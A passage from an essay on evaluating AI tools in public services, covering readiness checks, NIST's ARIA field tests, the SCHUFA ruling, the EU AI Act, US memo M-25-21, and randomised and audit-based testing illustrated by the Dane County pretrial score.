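| Data | Are addresses and income records current for the people it will score? |
| Human oversight | Are there enough trained officers to read every reply, and may they overrule the score? |
| Money | Who pays for maintenance and retraining after the pilot? |
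| Law | Does the agency have the power to use these data, and can claimants contest the result? |

The answers lead to a staged decision: not ready, internal testing only, a limited pilot or wider use. Legara and colleagues set no pass mark, because some gaps, such as unlawful data sharing, should stop a project, while others only limit its size.

Legara and colleagues developed the check from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need a health referral. Its developers had an early model within two months, but then took more than six months to arrange access to additional schools. The other project uses recordings of children reading aloud to look for early learning difficulties. Reviewers would not allow wider use until the project had, among other things, limits on who could see the risk scores and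 a way to refer children for help. Two projects cannot show that the check predicts success, and Legara and colleagues do not claim that it does. It is best used as an easy way to find reasons to wait.

The next stage is a field test. In 2024 NIST, the American standards institute, launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Testers check what an application's model can do, then try to make it fail, and finally watch people use the application under ordinary conditions. The pilot used low-stakes tasks such as planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot.

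Field testing of this kind can catch failures like those in the British chatbot experiment, where people left out symptoms or overlooked good advice. But it goes no further than the user's experience of the application. The fraud agency would learn whether officers understand the score, but it would still have to follow the claims through denial, appeal and repayment itself.

### What the law asks for

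European law already takes into account how people use a program's output. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. EU data protection law allows such decisions only under limited conditions and with safeguards. A fraud agency could not safely assume that an officer's signature exempts its process from this rule. The handoff data will show whether officers almost always follow the score.

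The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems for granting, reducing or reclaiming public benefits. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, the people it could affect, the likely harms, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. The EU has postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

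A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test AI before using it as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. Agencies must also assess the AI's impact, monitor it, and give people affected a way to seek human review or appeal where appropriate. They can waive these requirements in some circumstances.

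These rules cover much of the drawing in step one and some of the monitoring in step six. Neither the AI Act nor the memorandum requires a randomised comparison with the old process, so an agency could comply with both and still not know whether its tool helps.

### Cost, delay and the next model

Large trials of rare outcomes are often too expensive, and the Kenyan researchers decided against extending their trial partly for that reason. Many useful checks are much cheaper. If each audited file takes two hours, the audit of 400 denials takes 800 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. In the example, that is enough to show that the agency is wrongly refusing more than 15,000 people a year. Random assignment can also be cheap when an agency is introducing a tool to its offices in stages anyway, because it can draw lots for the order. A tool that can leave a household without income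 should get at least an audit, though a trial is unnecessary for one that only sorts the post.

Dane County illustrates the complaint about delay. Clark-Bernhardt's December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would supply the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The county made this change before it knew whether the score helped. The final report came four years later and found no improvement in outcomes.

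Part of that wait was unavoidable, since the researchers followed people for two years. But an agency can decide in advance what it will do in the meantime, for example by keeping the tool at half its offices until the first results arrive. It can also choose to measure some outcomes that appear quickly. Unopened letters show up within weeks, and wrong denials within a few months. The British Treasury's 2026 evaluation manual has a new annex on this approach, called "test and learn", according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*. Officials adapt a project in small steps before they assess its full impact. Small steps will not reveal rare or slow harms, so the larger study is still needed.

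Much of what a process test measures does not depend on the model, which weakens the last objection, that a new model will replace the old one before the results are in. A letter sent to an old address will not reach its recipient, whichever program flagged the claim. The records of a well-designed trial can also help to judge a later model. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3 the same information about the Dane County defendants that the PSA had used and asked it to choose between bail and release. Using the same method of upper and lower limits, they found that Llama 3, like the PSA, would have ordered needless bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones, but the researchers did not need a new trial to test it.

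The fraud agency could similarly run a new model on recent claims without showing officers the results, then sample the claims on which the old and new models disagree. If they disagree on 3% of a million claims, the agency needs to sample from only 30,000. This would show which model flags claims better, but not how officers will react to the new one, whose explanations may be more persuasive or whose mistakes may be of different kinds. To find that out, the agency would have to give the new model to a few randomly chosen officers first and compare their denials with those of their colleagues.
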